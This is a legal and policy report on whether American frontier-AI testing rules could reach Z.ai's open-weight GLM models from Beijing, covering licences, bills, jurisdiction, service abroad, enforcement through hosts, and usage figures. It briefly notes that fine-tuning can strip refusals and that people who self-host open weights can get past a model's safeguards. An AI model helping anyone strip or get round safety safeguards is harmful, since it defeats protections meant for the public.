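# Can American AI regulation bind foreign developers? The case of China's GLM models

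## Background: GLM, open weights and the American testing rules

Several American proposals of 2026 would require frontier models, the most capable AI models, to pass a safety test before release on the US market. At least one of them could cover foreign models as well as domestic ones. Such a rule would be harder to apply to Z.ai, a Beijing company, than to a company with offices in California and paying customers. Anyone can download Z.ai's GLM models for free, alter them, and run them without the company's knowledge, and Americans already use them in several ways.

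### Z.ai and the GLM series

GLM is a family of large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its maker was formerly called Zhipu AI. The company still goes by Zhipu (智谱) in China and uses Z.ai as its international brand, as TechNode explained in *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The current generation began with GLM-5, which, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, was released publicly on 11 February 2026.

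GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June 2026. Z.ai published it under the MIT licence, a common software licence that lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the work without paying or asking permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, completed an assessment on 8 July and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release (CAISI, 2026).

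| Version | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | Public, MIT licence |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Public |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Public, MIT licence |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Public from 25 August, Z.ai's own licence |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Promised after "safety hardening" |

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for further safety work, a delay it put at two weeks, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. The weights later came out under a new licence, which follows the MIT wording almost exactly but adds one condition, according to *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology firm noze. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group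 revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, stayed under the plain MIT licence. So a Chinese developer already sets a security condition, by contract, for the largest American cloud companies, which is roughly the reverse of what the American proposals would do.

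GLM-5.4 is Z.ai's current flagship model. When it launched on 23 November, subscribers to the company's paid coding plan could use it, but nobody could download it. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's promise to publish the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening". The Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经) reported in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) that the programming interface (API) would open only after a safety evaluation. The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, as IT之家 reported in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Z.ai had apparently not yet released the weights. 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reported that Z.ai's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December, with about three trillion parameters, four times the size of the present base model.

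### Open and closed models

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of which are active at any one step, according to Z.ai's repository page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on servers it controls. Users send text to those servers and get text back, so the developer can refuse some requests, keep records, change the model overnight or switch it off. A government with power over the developer therefore has power over every use of the model. In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government imposed export controls on them, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog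 to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers when it publishes the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open models, but warned that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist such prompts well.

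A model can start out closed and later become open. GLM-5.4 was effectively closed in its first days, because Z.ai alone decided who got access. For GLM-5.3, that period lasted eleven days, from the announcement on 14 August to the release of the weights on 25 August. A test could still change what the public receives only during this period, which is shorter than the 30 days that American reviewers have in mind.

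### Three ways to use GLM in the United States

The simplest way to use GLM is through Z.ai's own service. Anyone can chat with the model on the company's website, and programmers can pay for the API or a subscription. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, signed up for the coding plan and was running GLM-5.4 on launch day. Here GLM works like any closed model, in that Z.ai runs it, sees the requests and collects the payments.

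The second possibility is an American host, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access, or that stores the weights for others to download. 第一财经 reported on 6 October that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had begun to offer GLM-5.3 through Bedrock, its marketplace for models, and pays Z.ai a share of revenue based on usage. According to the report, this appeals to a Chinese developer because it brings in foreign sales without a sales network abroad. Amazon's revenue is far above $10 billion, so AWS would presumably have needed to pass Z.ai's security review or negotiate separate terms. The chip company NVIDIA distributes a copy of the GLM-5.2 weights from its own catalogue, where NVIDIA's *zai-org GLM-5.2* lists the MIT licence among the terms. Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish open models, stores the files for the whole series.

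Companies outside the United States can also host GLM. The French developer Mistral has sold access to GLM-5.4 from servers in the European Union since 2 December, the day Z.ai opened its own API. An American customer who lost access to GLM at home would still be technically able to send the same requests to Europe.

Finally, a user can download the weights and run them. Companies and universities have the equipment to run the full-size model, but most individuals don't. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Z.ai also publishes a more compact version about half that size, which is still more than one AI chip normally holds in memory. Smaller versions need less equipment, and demand for them is high. On 2 September, about a week after release, noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of the Flash version. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* later showed 410,074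 downloads of the main model in a month. Download counts are a poor measure of users, since one person or automated system can fetch the same file many times, but they show how widely the copies have spread.

American organisations have practical reasons to want such models. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. A rule that removed GLM from the market would have deprived Hugging Face of that defensive tool.

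### Derivative models

The MIT licence also lets anyone change the model and publish the result as a derivative model, often under a new name. Some changes are minor, such as quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the file fits on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the training on new examples, which can add skills or remove refusals. Z.ai encourages this and recommends software for it on its repository page. Its model card for GLM-5.3 lists 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones on Hugging Face. Nobody has to register a derivative, so the real number may well be higher.

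The GLM series shows how much later training can change a model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to the training that came afterwards. That training more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.4 also builds on the GLM-5 base and, according to Mistral, runs 28 of the base model's layers twice for each step of reasoning. Few outsiders have Z.ai's resources, and most derivatives will differ far less from their parent. Still, a regulator relying on a June test of GLM-5.2 would have known little about the hacking ability of a model with the same base two months later. A testing rule needs a way to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and with open weights, the person who made the change may have no connection to the developer.

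### The American rules in force

The federal scheme rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, national security agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", which are critical infrastructure firms that receive early access. Mingyan Liu described this process in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, and objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

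Participation is voluntary. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model, and the White House stressed on the day of signing that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The law firm Haug Partners, in *AI Regulation in Development* (2026), doubts that the scheme will have much effect unless developers see some advantage in joining, and suggests that the president may lack the power to compel them without new legislation. If so, a mandatory rule would face that obstacle even for American developers.

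On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework for these reviews, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for government review under security terms agreed by both sides. The document also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

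As a result, almost no rule applies to Z.ai. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two other Chinese series, and that restrictions on the use of Chinese models were being negotiated separately. Another person familiar with the discussions said that companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the US government, and added, "China doesn't care about that." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. An exemption for open models therefore largely exempts Chinese models, even if nobody in the White House intended that.

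The order was still voluntary when Liu published her critique on 9 October 2026. She proposed outside assessors for the classified tests and public criteria for trusted partners, but neither would bring in a developer that chose not to take part.

Although review is voluntary, the administration has still intervened case by case. Besides imposing controls on Anthropic's models, it pressed OpenAI to make significant changes before it released a new model that same summer. Both companies objected that these steps were excessive, but they are American and have staff, servers and customers within the government's reach.

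### The proposals for mandatory testing

By July 2026 the heads of three leading American AI companies had each asked for firmer oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Its reviews of frontier models would be voluntary at first, but developers would later have to pass them to deploy in the US market. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from the day it starts work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify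 countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

Hassabis's plan is the clearest about covering foreign developers. He writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the rules could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". The standards body would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, and everything below the threshold would be exempt. Ability alone would therefore decide whether a model like GLM was covered. Hassabis does not explain how the body would get a company in Beijing to submit a model. Altman's plan at least outlines an answer, since a country that wants American models or American customers has something to lose.

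In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and carry out plans to guard against catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to audits under CAISI, which would gain the power to make rules. A revenue threshold suits companies that sell access to their models better than developers that give their weights away, because a model can spread widely while earning its developer very little.

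Hassabis's idea had support inside the administration, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, similar to FINRA, that would report to the SEC. On 20 July Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that the plan was with the White House chief of staff, that Trump had not yet reviewed it, and that its funding and the SEC's role were still unclear. Under the framework of 3 August, companies instead submit their models voluntarily and directly to the government, not through an industry-funded body. It is uncertain whether the Bessent plan survived as a later step.

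### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish between jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for a person or an act. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance, for instance by searching an office, seizing property or collecting a fine. States often make rules about conduct abroad that affects them at home, but they can normally enforce those rules only on their own territory unless the foreign state agrees to help.

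Congress could, for example, forbid anyone to supply an untested frontier model to American users, in a statute that plainly covers Z.ai. That would be an exercise of jurisdiction to prescribe. But American inspectors would still need China's permission to enter Z.ai's offices in Beijing and copy the weights of an unreleased model or question the company's engineers. American authorities could collect a fine only from money and property within their reach.

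The size of this gap depends on how the model gets to the user. AWS and NVIDIA are American companies, so a court can order them to stop offering GLM. Z.ai controls the machines that run its own service, so the government would have to act through whatever the service depends on inside the United States, such as payment companies. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a server in Ohio is fully subject to American law, but the authorities would first have to find out about it, and Z.ai could not tell them because it does not know either. An American order to Hugging Face to take down the GLM-5 weights would not end the supply of copies, because Z.ai also publishes them on ModelScope, a Chinese site.

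## Legal authority over a developer abroad

In an American case against Z.ai, a court would ask whether Congress had made a rule that covers what the company did, and then whether the court had power over a business in Beijing. Someone would also have to deliver the court's papers and collect any money owed, so the company could lose every legal argument and still pay nothing. The case would start with a statute because, as Haug Partners noted, the president may lack the power to compel testing without Congress.

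### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This presumption against extraterritoriality guides how judges read statutes and doesn't limit what Congress may enact.

The modern version of the presumption against extraterritoriality comes from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2010. Australian investors had bought an Australian bank's shares outside the United States. They sued in New York because the alleged fraud began at the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida. The Court rejected the suit because nothing in the securities law clearly showed that it applied abroad. The law regulated buying and selling securities in the United States, so deceptive conduct in Florida was not enough. The Court also repeated an older rule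 that matters for AI bills, that a statute does not apply to conduct in other countries merely because its definition of commerce includes "foreign commerce".

*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps. A court first looks for a clear indication that the provision applies abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the provision's "focus", the conduct Congress wanted to regulate or the interests it wanted to protect, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If so, the case counts as domestic even if other conduct took place abroad. Judges apply the test to each provision separately. In *RJR Nabisco*, parts of the racketeering statute covered foreign crimes, but private plaintiffs could sue for damages only over an injury inside the United States. Congress would therefore be wise to state the foreign reach of both the duties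 and the penalties in an AI law.

*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) made the second step stricter. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from European companies that used its trademarks, mostly for sales in Europe. Five justices held that the trademark law applies only where the defendant used the mark in American commerce, and that confusion among American customers is not enough. The other four would have looked at where the confusion arose. Even the law's definition of commerce, which covers all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate, did not overcome the presumption.

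Under these cases, a rule about supplying a model in the United States is legally safer than a rule about training it in Beijing. When Z.ai's API answers an American subscriber's request, the company is supplying its model to someone in the United States. A court could apply a supply rule to that transaction without deciding whether the statute applies in China. A rule against training a frontier model without a safety plan would regulate engineers' work in Beijing. Unless Congress clearly included foreign training, a court would probably limit the rule to training in the United States. After *Abitron*, the government could not avoid that limit by arguing that the finished model endangers Americans.

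The drawback of a supply rule is that it doesn't cover models a developer uses only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) identify this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025 that would let regulators request a developer's code, data and weights. They found that its enforcement provisions apply only when a developer releases a system externally, so a company could still use a dangerous model internally. This limit makes the rule easier to defend legally when the developer is foreign, but it would also let Z.ai use an untested model internally with no time limit.

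Congress could also write a rule based on effects. A month after *Morrison*, it amended the securities laws to let the government sue over foreign conduct with a foreseeable and substantial effect in the United States. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests similar wording for Britain, to cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" there. The paper presents this as a backstop for emergencies and warns the government against asserting too much power abroad. For routine testing, it favors relying on credible assurances from foreign regulators.

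### What the bills and state laws cover

None of the main American texts requires a developer to pass a government test before release, but they show how legislators have defined the developers they want to cover. The federal discussion draft from June is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the draft's sponsors developed part of it into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes the full text of California's SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

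| Text | Words that decide coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained such a model | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
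| New York RAISE Act | models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

A developer does not need an American office to fall under any of these definitions. The June draft and the California law do not mention territory, so on a literal reading they cover anyone, anywhere, who trains a large enough model. A federal judge would apply the presumption against extraterritoriality to the draft and look for a domestic act, such as offering the model to Americans. California's courts apply a similar presumption to state statutes.

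The FRONTIER Act ties the developer to "interstate or foreign commerce" and uses the same phrase in its definition of deployment. This gives Congress a clear constitutional basis for the law, but under *Morrison* it is probably not enough to extend the law to conduct in China. Under the Act's registration duty, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without first filing a disclosure statement. A court could readily apply the ban on deploying to a model offered to Americans, but it probably would not apply the ban on developing to work done abroad. Developers must also list their principal place of business and, separately, each office in the United States. This suggests the drafters had foreign companies in mind, but it is not the clear indication that the Supreme Court requires.

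New York's clause is the most explicit, because it applies even if only part of a model's deployment or operation is in the state. California has no equivalent, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. MultiState adds that this required connection to the state may help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much states can burden trade beyond their borders.

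For Z.ai, the size threshold may matter more than any territorial wording. All four texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, so Z.ai would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Z.ai reported using 28.5 trillion for the initial training of GLM-5, which puts that run at about 7% of the threshold. Later reinforcement learning also counts, but it would have to use over ten times as much computing power as the initial run to reach the threshold. The GLM-5 models therefore very probably fall outside all four texts, even though CAISI ranked GLM-5.2 as the top open model at the time.

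The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. Officials who wanted to cover an efficient Chinese model that fell below it would have to ask Congress to change the law. A threshold based on test scores, as Hassabis proposed, would avoid this problem.

The heavier duties also depend on the developer's size, measured by revenue and, in the FRONTIER Act, AI spending as well. Under that act, a large developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, counted together with its affiliates. Only developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed outside assessor. California and New York both define a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million. None of the texts limits these figures to American revenue, so sales in China would count.

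By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees. If the act passed, the state laws would matter much less. Its clause overriding state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

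### Power over the company

Even if a statute covers Z.ai, a court also needs power over the company itself, called personal jurisdiction. The Constitution's due process guarantees limit this power. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), a defendant from elsewhere must have "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. A company based there can be sued over anything. Otherwise, the claim must be connected to business that the company deliberately directed at that place.

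Z.ai's paid service makes it fairly easy for American courts to claim authority over the company. Z.ai sells subscriptions to Americans and earns a share of what AWS charges for GLM-5.3. A claim that it supplied an untested model through either channel would arise directly from those contacts with the United States. Authority is harder to establish over a developer that only publishes files, because American courts have been reluctant to treat a public website as aimed at every place where people visit it.

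*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, decided in June 2025, strengthened the federal government's position. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank and their families had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority, but a federal appeals court threw out their judgment of about $655 million under the minimum contacts test. Congress responded with a 2019 law that treated the two organisations as consenting to American jurisdiction if they paid attackers' families or kept up certain activities in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment limits state courts partly to protect the states from one another. That concern does not apply to the federal government, which also has authority over foreign affairs, so the Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not impose the same limits on cases under federal law.

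Congress can therefore give federal courts more power over foreign defendants than a state could give its own courts, but the Court did not say how much more. It stressed that the 2019 law applied to a narrow group of defendants and to conduct closely tied to the United States and its foreign policy. Under this reasoning, a testing law that gave courts jurisdiction over anyone who knowingly offers a frontier model to Americans would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, though a law that covered every developer would be much riskier.

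None of the texts uses the jurisdiction that *Fuld* permits. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on jurisdiction over foreign developers, so the government would have to rely on a general federal procedural rule for defendants over whom no state has jurisdiction. *Fuld* does not help California or New York enforce their own laws, because the Fourteenth Amendment still governs state claims. California would need to show that Z.ai had directed its business specifically at California.

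### Serving papers and collecting fines in China

A lawsuit begins formally when the defendant receives the court's papers, a step called service. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, which requires an American plaintiff to send a request to China's Ministry of Justice. The ministry passes the papers to a Chinese court for delivery, which often takes many months. China has objected to service by post, and its law forbids foreign authorities from delivering legal papers on Chinese territory without permission. The Convention applies only to civil or commercial matters, and a state may refuse a request that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security. Chinese officials could refuse an American safety regulator's request on either ground.

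A refusal would not necessarily end the case. The Convention allows a judge to go ahead if six months pass without proof of delivery and the plaintiff has made reasonable efforts. Some American judges have also permitted service on Chinese companies by email, although others hold that the Convention rules it out.

Delay is a bigger problem in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order takes effect only "upon service on the frontier developer". If officials served the order through the Hague Service Convention, Z.ai could keep distributing the model for months before the order bound it.

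Federal law already requires foreign manufacturers of imported cars to appoint an agent in the United States to accept legal papers. If a manufacturer appoints nobody, officials can serve it by posting the papers in the office of the Secretary of Transportation. The FRONTIER Act calls for large developers to name three people for official inquiries, but it doesn't require any of them to be in the United States or to accept service.

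If Z.ai ignores the case and the court enters a default judgment, American authorities can take whatever the company owns in the United States, including money others owe it. The most obvious target is the revenue share from AWS, because a court can order Amazon to pay the government instead. Authorities might also be able to seize subscription payments while they pass through an American payment company. But Z.ai could give up this income or reroute some of it, and authorities would have nothing to seize from a developer without American income.

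The last option is to ask a Chinese court to collect the fine. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, but Chinese courts have sometimes enforced American judgments on the basis of reciprocity. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment in a private dispute over a share transfer, and guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in 2022 made such recognition easier. These precedents cover debts between private parties, not fines owed to a foreign government. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce one another's penal laws, a principle the US Supreme Court stated in 1825. The US government should therefore expect to collect nothing through Chinese courts, even apart from Chinese laws against complying with foreign measures.

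### An example: free weights and an unpaid fine

In a hypothetical case, Z.ai trains a larger GLM that does exceed 10²⁶ operations. It uploads the weights from Beijing to Hugging Face, sells nothing to Americans, publishes none of the required reports and ignores all correspondence.

Z.ai's best defence would be that it has not supplied any market. It has no American customers and charges nothing. Its only act, releasing the weights, took place in China, and every American copy exists because somebody in America chose to download it. This would be a strong argument if "supply" meant "sell".

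The legislators have largely closed off the argument that a free model falls outside the rules. All four texts define deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, whether or not they pay. American product safety law likewise covers dangerous goods that a company gives away. Congress's power over commerce probably covers free models too. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such use could, in aggregate, affect the national market. Free weights that companies use in place of paid models have a more obvious effect on trade.

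The defence is stronger on where the supply took place and whether Z.ai aimed it at the United States. Z.ai would say it published to the whole world and that the location of Hugging Face's servers is a coincidence. The government would answer that the company chose an American distributor and knew that Americans would use it. If the new model had licence terms similar to those of GLM-5.3, they would be useful evidence, because a company that demands a security review from the largest hosts presumably expects American cloud providers among its users. The government has the better argument on coverage, but the outcome on jurisdiction is uncertain. Congress could reduce the doubt by defining deployment as making a model available to people in the United States, from anywhere and with or without payment.

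Z.ai's liability would then differ under each text. Under the June draft, Z.ai would count as a frontier developer only if its worldwide revenue exceeded $50 million. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue minimum for its basic duties, so the Attorney General could sue over the missing transparency report and seek up to $1 million a day. California and New York could seek penalties only if Z.ai's revenue exceeded $500 million. New York would have the easier case because its law covers partial deployment in the state and Hugging Face has its headquarters there.

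In every version of this example, the government cannot collect the fine because Z.ai has no American income and no Chinese court will enforce it. The judgment would still make it costly for the company to return to the American market, since the government could seize its first payments from an American partner.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would go further, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations and up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order. China does not extradite its citizens, but Z.ai's executives could be arrested while travelling abroad, as Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, was in Canada in 2018 at the request of the United States.

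The order would also bind anyone who knows of it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer. Hugging Face would take a serious risk by keeping the files online after receiving notice. The order would also cover fine-tuned and quantised versions, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. But someone who had already downloaded the weights and had no dealings with Z.ai would probably not be acting in concert with it, and could keep running the model.

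## Enforcing the rule through American hosts and users

American courts can stop Amazon from selling access to GLM far more easily than they can collect a fine from Z.ai. A testing rule could therefore apply to the American companies that supply or build on Z.ai's models, rather than to Z.ai itself. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, see another advantage in this approach, because businesses that follow the rules have an interest in making sure their competitors do too. But Hacker and colleagues warn that the companies using a model cannot remove all of its risks.

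### Thomas's scheme

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who writes on AI governance, sets out the fullest version of this approach in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (30 July 2026). He proposes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body like FINRA that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. He would build the supervising agency out of CAISI.

American developers of frontier models would have to join the organisation and would elect some of its board. Foreign developers would have to follow its rules without a vote or a board seat. Thomas's practical reason is that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances they would need for sensitive cyber and biological tests. He also expects that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market. Foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges already follow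 rules they had no part in writing.

The scheme treats closed and open-weight models differently. For a closed foreign model, the law would bar cloud hosts, resellers and deployers from providing access until the organisation had certified the version offered in the United States. Thomas thinks open-weight developers have no incentive to comply, so the burden would fall on American deployers. To avoid having each deployer test the same model, the supervising agency could test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it cleared. Companies could deploy only registered models. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and resubmit it, but would have to pay for the new test. Each deployer would also attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

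A levy on computing providers would fund the organisation, with limits set by Congress as a percentage of computing spending. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so a company running GLM on rented American servers would contribute even if Z.ai paid nothing. Thomas does not specify whether the levy would also cover the registry, which belongs to the supervising agency, so Congress might have to fund the registry's tests separately.

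The registry would also have to keep up with new releases. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2 came out. That is quick, but with a registry, American companies would have had to wait those 22 days before using the model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 37 days later.

The initial threshold is a bigger problem. Thomas would start with the threshold used in the federal bills and state laws, 10²⁶ operations, which the GLM-5 models very probably don't reach. If the registry also used that threshold, it would not cover them. He wants the supervising agency to eventually replace the threshold with a capability test, but to cover GLM, the agency would have to use that test from the start.

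### The points of control

Z.ai's own website, API and coding plan involve no American host. The government could order payment companies to refuse charges from Z.ai and forbid American businesses to subscribe. It could also try to make internet providers block the site, a much more drastic step. A determined individual could get around all of this with a foreign payment method and a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. Thomas accepts that even sophisticated blocking would not stop them.

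Cloud hosts are much easier to control. AWS could remove GLM-5.3 from Bedrock in a day, and it knows which customers to notify. But AWS also rents out plain servers where customers can install GLM themselves, and it normally doesn't look at what they run. Renting out a machine hardly counts as "providing access" to GLM, so the customer would be responsible for checking the registry. Customers could also use a host abroad, such as Mistral.

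Resellers pass requests on to other companies' servers. OpenRouter, for example, gives programmers hundreds of models through a single account. The government could order it to stop offering unregistered models to American customers. OpenRouter would need to know where its customers are and whether each host runs the version that passed the test. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August. Stripe has a large American business to protect, which would give OpenRouter good reason to comply. Resellers outside the United States could continue as before.

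Thomas names cloud hosts, resellers and deployers, but a download site that only stores files may be none of these. Congress would have to decide whether Hugging Face must take down unregistered models or may keep them available for research. A removal order would probably face a First Amendment challenge, since some federal courts have treated computer code as speech.

Hugging Face could use automated checks to screen the models that account for nearly all of its downloads. It holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey. But an earlier Hugging Face survey, covered in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), found that 1.5% of model repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Removing models from Hugging Face would still leave the copies on ModelScope and those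 that people already have.

Apple and Google could remove a Z.ai app from their American app stores. This would have little effect on GLM, because programmers use the API and anyone else can open the website in a browser. The stores would also find it hard to spot other companies' apps that use GLM, since the model runs on a remote server and isn't part of the app they review.

The government can directly order business users to use only registered models, keep records and sign the attestation. A large company that lied would be taking a real risk, because it has auditors, insurers and employees who might report a violation. The rule would work less well where a company does not know which model is inside a product it buys.

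That leaves private machines, where most violations would go unnoticed. Hardware somewhat limits what a person can run at home. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the overall leader on a general index of ability, and the best model for a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. Hobbyists can therefore run useful models themselves, and they can rent a larger machine by the hour to run the full-size GLM.

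### How widely Americans use Chinese models

The highest figures come from OpenRouter, which measures use in tokens. Quartz (2026) reported in July that American companies on the platform had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The Chinese share of traffic had been 4.5% in the first half of 2025. By August, the Chinese share among American businesses had reached 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

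These figures exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenRouter's customers are more likely than most to shop around. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts businesses instead. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 5.8% of the customers that spent money on AI in June used a model-serving platform, a service that offers many open and Chinese models. The share was 4.5% in January and, as Fortune (2026) reported, 6.1% in July. Ramp calls this measure an imperfect proxy and describes adoption as "still very low". Some of those businesses will have used only American models on the platforms, but a company that runs a free model on its own servers would not be counted.

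The two sets of figures are compatible because a small group of companies that use AI heavily can send most of their requests to Chinese models while the great majority of businesses send none. This is convenient for a regulator, since a rule that applied to a few thousand heavy users and their suppliers would cover much of the traffic.

There are fewer figures for GLM itself. Vercel, an American platform for building web applications, told CNBC that customers had adopted GLM-5.2 faster than any other model it tracked in 2026. In the first full week, the number of customers using it grew about eightyfold, though from a very small base. Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that GLM-5.3-Flash was the second most used model worldwide on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October, with 12.2 trillion of 172 trillion tokens. A registry limited to frontier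 models might leave out this smaller version, the GLM that people use most.

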